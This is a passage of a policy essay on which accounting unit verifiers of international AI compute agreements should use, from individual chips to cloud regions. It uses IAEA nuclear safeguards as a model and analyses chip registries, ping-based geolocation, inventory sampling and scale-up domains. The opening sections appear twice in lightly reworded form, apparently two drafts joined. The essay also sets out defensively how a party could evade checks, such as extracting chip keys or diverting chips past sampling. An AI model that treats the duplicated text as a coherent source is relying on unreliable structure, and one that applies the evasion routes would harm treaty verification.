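# Choosing the accounting unit for AI compute: chips, racks, data halls, campuses or cloud regions

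## What an accounting unit does, in nuclear safeguards and in AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit this capacity or monitor its use. Any such agreement needs a declaring party, the state or company that reports what compute it has, and a verifier, the separate body that checks the report.

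An accounting unit is the bounded set of AI hardware for which the declaring party makes one declaration and the verifier draws up one balance. The party has to choose the unit before it reports anything. A company could report individual chips by serial number, racks, buildings, a whole site behind one grid connection, or the total in one of the areas that a cloud provider markets as a region. If it reports only a regional total, it can move chips between its buildings without telling anyone. Reporting by rack would require it to file a change every time a technician moves a rack to another room, and would reveal more about how it builds its machines.

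*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that go into AI by how specialized they are and how much space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialized and take up more space than data, so a verifier can account for them with less prying into unrelated activity than counting data or electricity would involve.

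### The material balance area

Nuclear inspectors have used an accounting unit for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's template for the agreements behind those checks. Its accounting unit is the material balance area. An area qualifies, regardless of its walls, ownership or size, if someone can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the inventory inside.

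Measurement happens at key measurement points, which are places where the material takes a form that an operator can weigh or assay. They include the inputs and outputs of the area and its stores. From those measurements the operator draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = (beginning inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The last term is the amount staff find when they take stock. "Receipts" and "shipments" cover all increases and decreases, including the plutonium that a reactor makes and the uranium that it burns. The eCFR's *§ 74.4 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the same equation under the name "inventory difference".

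Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 250 kg and ships 230 kg. Its book inventory is then 400 + 250 − 230 = 420 kg. The staff stop the line, weigh and sample everything, and find 419 kg. The material unaccounted for is the difference, 1 kg.

That kilogram may be only measurement error, since scales and laboratory assays are imprecise. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) lists the relative uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close a balance: 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and 25 percent for separate waste stores. On 420 kg, 0.3 percent is about 1.3 kg, so a gap of 1 kg is within one standard deviation. At a plant ten times as big with equally good instruments, the uncertainty is about 13 kg, and somebody who removes 5 kg has a decent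 chance of going undetected. For a balance of 800 kg of plutonium, an uncertainty of 1 percent is 8 kg, roughly what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

The boundary affects what the findings cover as well as the arithmetic. Under paragraph 30 of the IAEA template, the technical conclusion of the inspection work states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, and within what limits of accuracy. Operators also keep their records by area, and states file their reports the same way. By the same logic, a verifier who adopts the data hall as the unit for AI compute will end up with findings about data halls.

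The findings also cover only what somebody declared. Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that the early IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while inspections were going on. Every declared balance can close while a secret plant, or a secret data center, runs somewhere else.

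### Four criteria for drawing the line

Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA four criteria for setting the boundaries between areas. With slight adaptation, they also work as a test for any accounting unit in AI.

1. The size of an area should be related to the accuracy with which the operator can close its balance. For a plain count of chips this hardly matters, because a careful count has almost no error at any size. It matters a lot once the verifier tries to estimate what the chips have been doing. If that estimate is off by 5 percent, the error is worth 50 chips in a unit of 1,000 and 5,000 chips in a unit of 100,000.
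2. The IAEA should take advantage of containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals, cameras and the like, to make sure that nothing enters or leaves except past a measurement point. A building with one loading dock scores well here. A set of rented cages in a dozen shared buildings scores badly.
3. The IAEA may combine several areas into one, even at distinct sites, when it judges this consistent with its verification requirements. It already does something similar for small holdings: a "catch-all" area can cover many minor locations across a state. The AI counterpart would be a single account for a company's scattered small clusters, or for a cloud region.
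4. If the state asks, the IAEA may set up a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then check what enters and leaves that step and need not study the step itself. AI developers have plenty of candidates for such treatment, starting with the weights of their models and their training code.

No single size of unit satisfies all four criteria. Poor measurement is a reason to keep areas small, and the cost of inspection is a reason to merge them. The fourth criterion can favor either, depending on where the secret is. INFCIRC/153 does not weight the criteria and presents them as an open list, so the inspectors have to use judgment.

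### Bulk material and countable items

Inspectors have to measure uranium powder in a hopper, but once the uranium is in finished fuel assemblies, they can count the assemblies.

*Selection of material balance areas and item control areas* (1975), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses this difference to define two kinds of area. In a material balance area, every quantity that moves in or out must have a measured value. In an item control area, the operator tracks discrete items by identity and count and relies on quantities determined earlier. Except for sealed sources, these items must be tamper-safed, which means that their containers or vaults have devices that clearly show whether anyone has interfered since the measurement. The NRC reviewed the guide in 2015, noted issues for future consideration, and still lists it.

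In a bulk area, the IAEA expects some material unaccounted for and compares the amount with the measurement uncertainty. In an item area, the amount should be zero. A nonzero amount points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, and calls for an investigation.

AI chips look like ideal items. Several works treat them this way, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which inspectors at a data center would use unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present and count the chips to check that none is missing.

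## What an accounting unit does, in nuclear safeguards and in AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit this capacity or monitor its use. Any such agreement needs a declaring party, the state or company that reports what it has, and a verifier, the body that checks the report.

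Before reporting anything, the declaring party has to choose an accounting unit, the bounded set of AI hardware for which it makes one declaration and the verifier draws up one balance. The unit could be a single chip, listed by serial number, or a rack, a building, a whole site behind one grid connection, or everything in one of the areas that a cloud provider markets as a region. A company that reports only a regional total can move chips between its buildings in that region without telling anybody. If it reports by rack, it has to file a change every time a technician moves a chip to another rack, and it reveals more about how it builds its machines.

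*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that go into AI by how specialized they are and how much space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialized and take up substantial space, so a verifier who counts them instead of data or electricity can pry less into unrelated activity.

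### The material balance area

Nuclear inspectors have used an accounting unit called the material balance area for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's template for the agreements behind those checks, and it defines the unit. An area qualifies if it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the inventory inside. The definition does not mention walls, ownership or size.

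Measurement happens at key measurement points, which are places where the material takes a form that an operator can measure. They include the inputs and outputs of the area and its stores. From those measurements the operator draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = (beginning inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The last term is the amount staff find when they take stock. "Receipts" and "shipments" cover all increases and decreases, including the plutonium a reactor makes and the uranium it burns. In US regulations, the result of the same equation is called the inventory difference, as defined in *§ 74.4 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations.

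Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 250 kg and ships 230 kg. The book inventory is 400 + 250 − 230 = 420 kg. The staff stop the line, weigh and sample everything, and find 419 kg. The difference, 1 kg, is the material unaccounted for.

That kilogram may be measurement error, since scales and laboratory assays are not exact. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) lists the relative uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close a balance: 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and 25 percent for separate waste stores. On 420 kg, 0.3 percent is about 1.3 kg, so a gap of 1 kg is within one standard deviation. At a plant ten times as big with equally good instruments, the uncertainty is about 13 kg, and somebody who removes 5 kg has a decent chance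 of going undetected. On 800 kg of plutonium, 1 percent is 8 kg, roughly what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

The choice of accounting unit also determines what the verifier's findings describe. Under paragraph 30 of the IAEA template, the technical conclusion of an inspection states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, and within what limits of accuracy. Operators also keep their records by area, and states file their reports by area. By the same logic, a verifier who adopts the data hall as the unit for AI compute will produce findings about data halls.

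The findings also cover only what someone has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification and finds that the early IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The accounts can balance at every declared site while a secret plant, or a secret data center, runs somewhere else.

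### Four criteria for drawing the line

Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA four criteria for drawing the boundaries of material balance areas. With slight adaptation, the same criteria can be used to test any accounting unit for AI compute.

1. The size of an area should be related to the accuracy with which the operator can close its balance. For a plain count of chips this hardly matters, because a careful count has almost no error at any size. It matters a lot once the verifier tries to estimate what the chips have been doing. If that estimate is off by 5 percent, the error is worth 50 chips in a unit of 1,000 and 5,000 chips in a unit of 100,000.
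2. The IAEA should take advantage of containment and surveillance (walls, seals, cameras and the like) to make sure that nothing enters or leaves without passing a measurement point. A building with one loading dock scores well here. A set of rented cages in a dozen shared buildings scores badly.
3. The IAEA may combine several areas into one, even at distinct sites, when it judges this consistent with its verification requirements. It has a similar device for small holdings, a "catch-all" area that covers many minor locations in a state. The AI counterpart would be a single account for a company's scattered small clusters, or for a cloud region.
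4. If the state asks, the IAEA may set up a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then check what enters and leaves that step and need not study the step itself. AI developers have plenty of candidates for such treatment, starting with the weights of their models and their training code.

No single size of unit satisfies all four criteria. Poor measurement is a reason to keep areas small, and the cost of inspection is a reason to merge them. The fourth criterion can be a reason for either, depending on where the secret is. INFCIRC/153 doesn't weight the criteria and leaves the list open, so the inspectors have to use judgment.

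### Bulk material and countable items

Inspectors account for uranium differently depending on its form. They have to measure powder in a hopper, but they can count finished fuel assemblies.

*Selection of material balance areas and item control areas* (1975), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses this difference to define two kinds of area. In a material balance area, every quantity that moves in or out must have a measured value. In an item control area, the operator tracks discrete items by identity and count and relies on a previously determined quantity. To rely on that quantity, the operator needs tamper-safing devices on containers or vaults that show clearly whether anyone has interfered since the measurement. Sealed sources are exempt from this requirement. The NRC still lists the guide, after a 2015 review that noted issues for future consideration.

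In a bulk area, the IAEA expects some material to be unaccounted for and compares the amount with the measurement uncertainty. In an item area, the amount should be zero, and any other result points to a problem inspectors should investigate, such as a bookkeeping mistake.

AI chips look like ideal items to count. In one check from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors visit a data center, use unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, and count them to make sure none is missing. If a building starts with 10,000 chips, takes delivery of 400 and sends back 150 that failed, the inspector should find 10,250. If the inspector finds 10,249, the difference cannot be put down to imprecise measuring equipment.

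The analogy fails for what the item contains. In the US rules, an item is a discrete quantity or container of nuclear material that is *not undergoing processing* and has a fixed quantity on record. A seal on a drum keeps that record accurate, but no seal on an AI chip can determine what the chip computes next week, and a chip in a working data center is in use nearly all the time. Item control can therefore cover the hardware but not the computation, which has no stock to weigh before and after.

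Two other requirements in the NRC guide apply more directly to AI. A plant needs enough areas to localize a loss or theft and identify how it happened, which is a reason to avoid very large units. A single designated individual must also have custody of everything in an area. This is awkward for AI, where one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the computing time.

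### Measures and levels of AI compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A count of FLOP measures work done, such as the total used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures capacity. Because chips differ in speed, people often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used NVIDIA chip that can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of that from the same chips.

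Converting chips to H100-equivalents by speed hides differences in memory. NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. Sixteen H20s therefore amount to 2.4 H100-equivalents by speed and 19 by memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose unit is the covered chip cluster, a set of co-located or networked chips above 16 H100-equivalents in capacity or memory. A cluster of sixteen H20s would fall under the treaty because of its memory alone.

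Chips sit in racks, and in some designs very fast links join the chips within a rack, or across many racks, into a scale-up domain that works almost as one machine. Racks stand in data halls, which are rooms with their own cooling and power distribution. One or more halls make a building, and one or more buildings on a continuous site under one operator make a campus. A cloud region, by contrast, is a named service area that the provider defines, with availability zones that may each hold several buildings.

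| Level | What marks its edge | Rough size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The physical part, with its identifier | 1 to 4 H100-equivalents |
| Rack or pod | Very fast links between chips | 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, in a common NVIDIA rack; more than 9,000 chips in Google's largest pods |
| Data hall or building | Walls, doors, power feeds | 5 to 200 megawatts; 7,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents |
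| Campus | Site boundary and grid connection | 100 megawatts to about 1 gigawatt; 140,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents |
| Cloud region | The provider's own service map | No standard size; usually several buildings, often on several sites |

The figures in the table are orders of magnitude. Those for buildings and campuses assume that the operator fills them with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, which draws about 130 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of computing load corresponds to about 770 racks. The figure would be lower for a site full of older chips and higher for one with the newest. The largest campus holds more than a million times the capacity of the smallest unit in the table. Seven of the 72 chips in one GB200 rack together exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

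The boundaries of a unit can be unclear in nuclear rules too. The eCFR defines a plant as a set of operations coordinated into a single effort on the same site, though not necessarily in the same building. A laboratory that also serves outside customers counts as a separate plant. By analogy, four buildings that train one developer's model might be one unit, and a fifth building next door that rents to any customer might be another.

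### Chip diversion and use diversion

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips in one building. If it then moves 2,000 of them to a warehouse abroad, that is chip diversion, which means removing declared chips from the place or owner under which they were declared. If it leaves every chip in place but secretly uses them at night to train a model, that is use diversion. An inspector with a list of serial numbers will notice the missing chips but won't detect the secret training.

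Baker and colleagues base their verification framework on nearly the same distinction. Companies would declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. The verifier would then have to establish that declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses and that no undeclared clusters exist, whether inside known data centers or at separate sites. An undeclared cluster could contain chips diverted from declared units or chips that were bought and never declared, and no balance for a declared unit will reveal the latter.

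A cheat will pick whichever route is less likely to be detected, so a regime is about as good as its weaker half. Baker and colleagues note that small violations of both kinds can add up to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each kind at half the level that counts as large-scale overall.

Different checks work at different levels, so a regime may well need more than one accounting boundary. Serial numbers identify individual chips. Power accounting, another check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compares the electricity a data center draws with what its declared chips should need, to build confidence that it contains no extra ones. This works wherever there is a trustworthy meter, but an inspector cannot tell from a meter at the edge of a campus which hall the extra load is in.

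### An open choice

The nuclear rules do not settle which boundary to use, because INFCIRC/153 prescribes no size for a material balance area. The IAEA determines the areas after examining design information from the state, and they can be as small as one process step or as wide as a catch-all area. AI compute accounting can use the same procedure and the four criteria.

Existing AI proposals do not settle the choice of accounting unit either. Each uses a boundary without defending it against the alternatives, and treating their definitions as positions on this question involves some interpretation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to the IAEA's itemized inventory is a confidential report of all the hardware at a data center, from chips and memory to networking and cooling. Krawec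 rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand such reports. The paper does not discuss how to divide a data center into areas. Baker and colleagues define a large cluster by who controls it, so thousands of high-end chips under a single entity count as one cluster even if they are spread over many locations. The draft treaty defines a cluster by co-location or network links, and would require covered clusters to be in declared facilities.

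Suppose a company has 6,000 chips in three rented data centers, each in a different city. Under Krawec's scheme, it would file three inventories. Baker and colleagues would count one cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would count one cluster if the company has networked the sites and three if it has not.

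## Counting individual chips

If the accounting unit is the chip, a company with 6,000 chips in three cities declares 6,000 chips, regardless of how it has networked them or who owns the buildings. Each chip has its own line in the books, with a balance of one if the chip is at its recorded location and zero if it isn't.

AI chips are better suited to individual counting than most goods. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A registrar can therefore record each chip as it leaves one of a few factories and follow it through every later sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centers. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting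 better at training one model across many sites, so a small building can be part of a large training run.

Counting chips from the factory onward also helps reveal undeclared hardware. Suppose manufacturers report shipping a million chips and recyclers report destroying 20,000. If owners declare only 940,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. A verifier who starts from a list of declared buildings has no such total to compare against. The method misses chips from manufacturers outside the agreement, as well as chips that left the factory before the registry opened, unless their owners declare them.

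### From factory to scrapyard

A registry could follow a chip through seven steps.

1. **Identifier.** The manufacturer gives the chip a serial number and stores a private cryptographic key in its circuits. The chip can use the key to sign messages, which lets someone at a distance check which chip is answering. The rules also have to say what one chip is. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have two pieces of silicon in one package, so a registrar who counted silicon would get twice the number.
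2. **First owner.** The manufacturer reports the serial number, the model and the buyer before the chip leaves the factory.
3. **Transfer.** At every sale the seller and the buyer file matching notices. The chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer confirms receipt.
4. **Installation.** The owner reports the building where the chip will run, and the verifier can now check the entry against something physical.
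5. **Failure.** The operator reports that the chip has stopped working. It remains on the operator's account, since a chip that someone calls broken may still work.
6. **Replacement.** The new chip arrives with its own number and history, and never takes over the number of the old one.
7. **Scrapping.** The registrar closes the line when the manufacturer or a licensed recycler confirms that it has destroyed the chip.

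The third step is probably the weakest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. If every owner reports only its own purchases, one dishonest reseller can break the chain of ownership records.

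In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report on enforcing US export controls, Feldgoise and two colleagues propose making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, or the chip designers, or trusted third parties.

### Locating a chip from a distance

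An owner can enter any address in a registry, so registry entries need checking. The CSET team reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation for whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It found that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, currently meet all four criteria.

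Ping-based verification uses signal delay to limit where a chip could be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away. This puts the chip within a circle around the landmark, and with several landmarks, it must be where the circles overlap.

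Busy networks and indirect cable routes can only lengthen the delay. A smuggled chip therefore cannot look closer than it is as long as its key is safe, but a chip that is where its owner says it is may look farther away and trigger a false alarm. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, attributes these false alarms to a fixed allowance for congestion and proposes measuring congestion at the time of each query.

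The CSET researchers call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That result concerns smuggling, where a chip usually ends up in another country. It may not hold for an agreement under which inspectors need to know which building a chip is in.

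Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes this figure to CSET, citing a Tech Times article.

Suppose that 20 miles means the estimate is never more than 32 km from the chip's true position. If someone moves a chip less than 64 km, the new estimate can still fall within 32 km of the declared address, and the verifier has no grounds for complaint. Beyond 64 km it can't. This has different consequences at different scales:

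- **Country:** usually distinguishable. Borders are a problem, though. The centers of Singapore and Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, are only about 25 km apart.
- **City:** distinguishable if the cities are far apart, like Paris and Lyon. A move across one metropolitan area could go unnoticed.
- **Campus:** distinguishable only if no other possible site is nearby. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the densest concentrations of data centers in the world, would fit inside the 32 km circle more than twice over by area.
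- **Building:** not distinguishable from its neighbors.

Pings also work only when a chip is switched on and connected. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they offer little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse, stages that make up much of the route from the first owner to installation. It suggests using pings as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

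### NVIDIA's location requirement

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. A small program on each server sends inventory and health data to NVIDIA's cloud service. The tool also measures the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers, which can indicate what country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters.

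The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News reports that signed self-reporting works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and that NVIDIA did not give a start date or say what happens to a provider that declines. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

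The US Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require them for advanced chips. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, had called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

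### Counting a sample

Inspectors have to visit a building to confirm which chips are in it. Reading 100,000 serial numbers would take a long time, but they can check a random sample.

Suppose a company declares N chips, m of them are missing, and the inspectors look for n of the declared serial numbers. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The inspectors find nothing wrong only if all m escape:

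chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If 100 of 100,000 declared chips are missing and inspectors check 3,000 at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The exact formula for drawing without replacement gives nearly the same result. On average, the inspectors would find three gaps.

| Chips checked, of 100,000 | Chance of a gap if 100 are missing | Chance of a gap if 10 are missing |
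|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 40% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 65% |

The first thousand checks add far more to the chance of detecting a theft than the third thousand, but small thefts take many checks to catch. The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, so a cheat who removes 17 H100s has enough for a covered cluster. Inspectors would have to check about 16,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 17 are gone.

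Merging accounts doesn't reduce the number of chips inspectors need to check. If ten such sites became a single account of a million chips, inspectors would still need to check about 3 percent of them, roughly 30,000, to have the same chance of noticing that 100 were missing.

The formula assumes that the inspectors pick serial numbers at random and that the operator doesn't learn them in time to move chips around. Checking whole racks would be quicker, but it can greatly reduce the chance of finding missing chips. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks, and checking 3,000 chips means opening about 42 of them. If the operator took all 100 missing chips from two racks, the chance that the inspectors open either one is only 6 percent.

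### Paperwork and repairs

The most obvious objection to a chip registry is its size, but this seems manageable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by speed at 8-bit precision. The number of chips differs from this figure because chips vary in speed, but a worldwide registry would clearly need millions of records. US states register more than 250 million vehicles, each with a number, an owner and a history of transfers, and many are worth less than an AI chip.

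Security features cost money too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that the chipmaker Infineon looked into embedding location tracking in 2020 but dropped the idea after finding that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Even a hundred times that $3 increase would add only 1 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip.

Another objection, made in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that a mandatory tracking system is too simple for the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Smugglers, for example, won't file transfer notices. But when a chip drops out of the records, the last owner on file has to explain where it went. The CSET researchers make a similarly limited claim for location checks, which they think would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

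Repairs are harder to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of chips fail each year. A site with 100,000 chips then replaces 3,000 a year, or about eight a day. If the operator reports replacements once a month, as many as 250 chips can be out of place because of repairs, and a sample of 3,000 could include seven or eight of them. Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing these from the three gaps that a theft of 100 chips would add. With daily reports, no more than about eight chips would be out of place, and most samples would include none of them.

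A single repair can also move several chips. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack the 72 chips sit in trays of four, so a technician who swaps a tray because of one bad chip changes four lines in the registry. If the accounting unit were the building, the operator would have nothing to report as long as the tray stayed inside it.

An operator could also report 100 working chips as broken and ship them to a secret site. A failed chip should therefore stay on the account until someone independent confirms its destruction. Under a treaty, inspectors could witness the scrapping or seal the failed chips in a storeroom until their next visit.

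### Forged identifiers

A ping shows where the key is, which is normally where the chip is. If a cheater can extract the key, an ordinary computer in the declared building can answer the landmark's messages while the chip runs elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Key extraction matters more for a treaty than for export controls, because the cheater may be a state with its own laboratories and physical possession of the chips.

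One possible defense is to replace the stored key with a fingerprint of the individual chip, as Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. It would have to perform about as well on a whole fleet, because an error rate of 0.1 percent among 100,000 chips would produce 100 false mismatches, as many as there are missing chips in the sampling example.

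On-site inspectors have an easier job. They can see that a real chip is in the tray, have it sign a fresh message, and check the signature against the serial number on the label. Anyone who moved labels from good chips to broken ones would fail this test, because a broken chip can't sign anything. But if the operator has already reported a chip as failed, inspectors can check only its label. Cameras and controlled exits can make it harder to swap chips between visits.

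### A full count and a secret training run

The most serious objection to counting chips is that even a perfect count can't detect use diversion, which is undeclared work on chips that never leave their racks. Voltgrid News notes that location checks can't show who is using a chip either. A customer abroad can therefore rent a chip without moving it, a gap that US rules on remote access are meant to address.

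The chip count does set a ceiling on computation. If the 100,000 chips are H100s, they can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 16-bit precision. A verifier needs this figure to measure use, and it is only as accurate as the count. If the company declares work that accounts for half of the ceiling, the registry can't show whether the other half was idle time or a secret training run.

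## Racks and pods: accounting by tightly connected groups of chips

A chip count cannot reveal a secret training run, but a large run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over fast links. The fastest links join chips into groups called scale-up domains. Bandwidth (the amount of data that can pass per second) falls sharply at the edge of a domain. A verifier who uses the domain as the accounting unit therefore has relatively little traffic to watch at the boundary, and can work out how much the chips inside could do on their own.

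Three proposals rely on groups of this kind without arguing for the domain as an accounting unit, and each draws the boundary differently.

### Where bandwidth drops

The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split each model across a group of chips that swap partial results many times in every training step. Developers also run many copies of the model on different data and combine what the copies have learned at the end of each step. Swapping partial results requires the fastest links engineers can build, while combining the copies happens less often and can use slower links.

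Data centers have a scale-up network inside each domain and a slower scale-out network between domains. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, in which every chip in a 72-chip rack connects to switches in that rack and can reach any other chip there at high speed. A separate frontend network connects to the internet and storage.

| System | Chips per domain | Bandwidth inside, per chip | Bandwidth outward, per chip | Drop at the edge |
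|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 9-fold |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2.4 TB/s | 0.05 TB/s | 24- to 48-fold |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 2 TB/s | – | – |

The first row comes from a preliminary datasheet that NVIDIA published in June 2026. A whole rack has 260 terabytes per second (TB/s) of internal bandwidth, about 9 times its outward bandwidth of 28.8 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the outward bandwidth at 1.6 terabits per second per chip, or 0.2 TB/s. The datasheet's outward figure of 0.4 TB/s per chip presumably counts both directions, as its internal figure of 3.6 TB/s per chip does.

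For Google's chip, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives a bandwidth of 19.2 terabits per second inside the group and 400 gigabits per second out of it, a 48-fold drop. The drop is 24-fold if the first figure counts both directions and the second only one. Huawei's figure is calculated from the 16.3 petabytes per second that TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) gives for the whole system.

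These systems are at different stages of release. NVIDIA lists its rack as in full production. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8t as "coming soon" and offered the previous generation, with 9,216 chips per pod. According to Epoch AI, the Huawei chip used in the Atlas 950 is scheduled for the last quarter of 2026.

NVIDIA's and Huawei's domains also differ in physical size. NVIDIA's is one rack. Huawei's has 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of communication equipment and covers about 1,000 square meters, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

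### The covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that groups chips partly by how they are connected. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. A group is a covered chip cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of speed or 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each are therefore a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them.

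The definition uses a threshold of 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. This is very slow for a data center, where a single Vera Rubin chip has an outward link 64 times as fast, so all the racks in a data hall will normally count as one cluster, however much bandwidth drops between them. The definition establishes which groups of chips a party has to declare, but it sets no upper limit on cluster size, so it doesn't establish where one account should end and the next begin on a large site.

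The number 16 is connected to a cap on training. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For sixteen H100s at 50 percent of their 16-bit peak, the calculation is:

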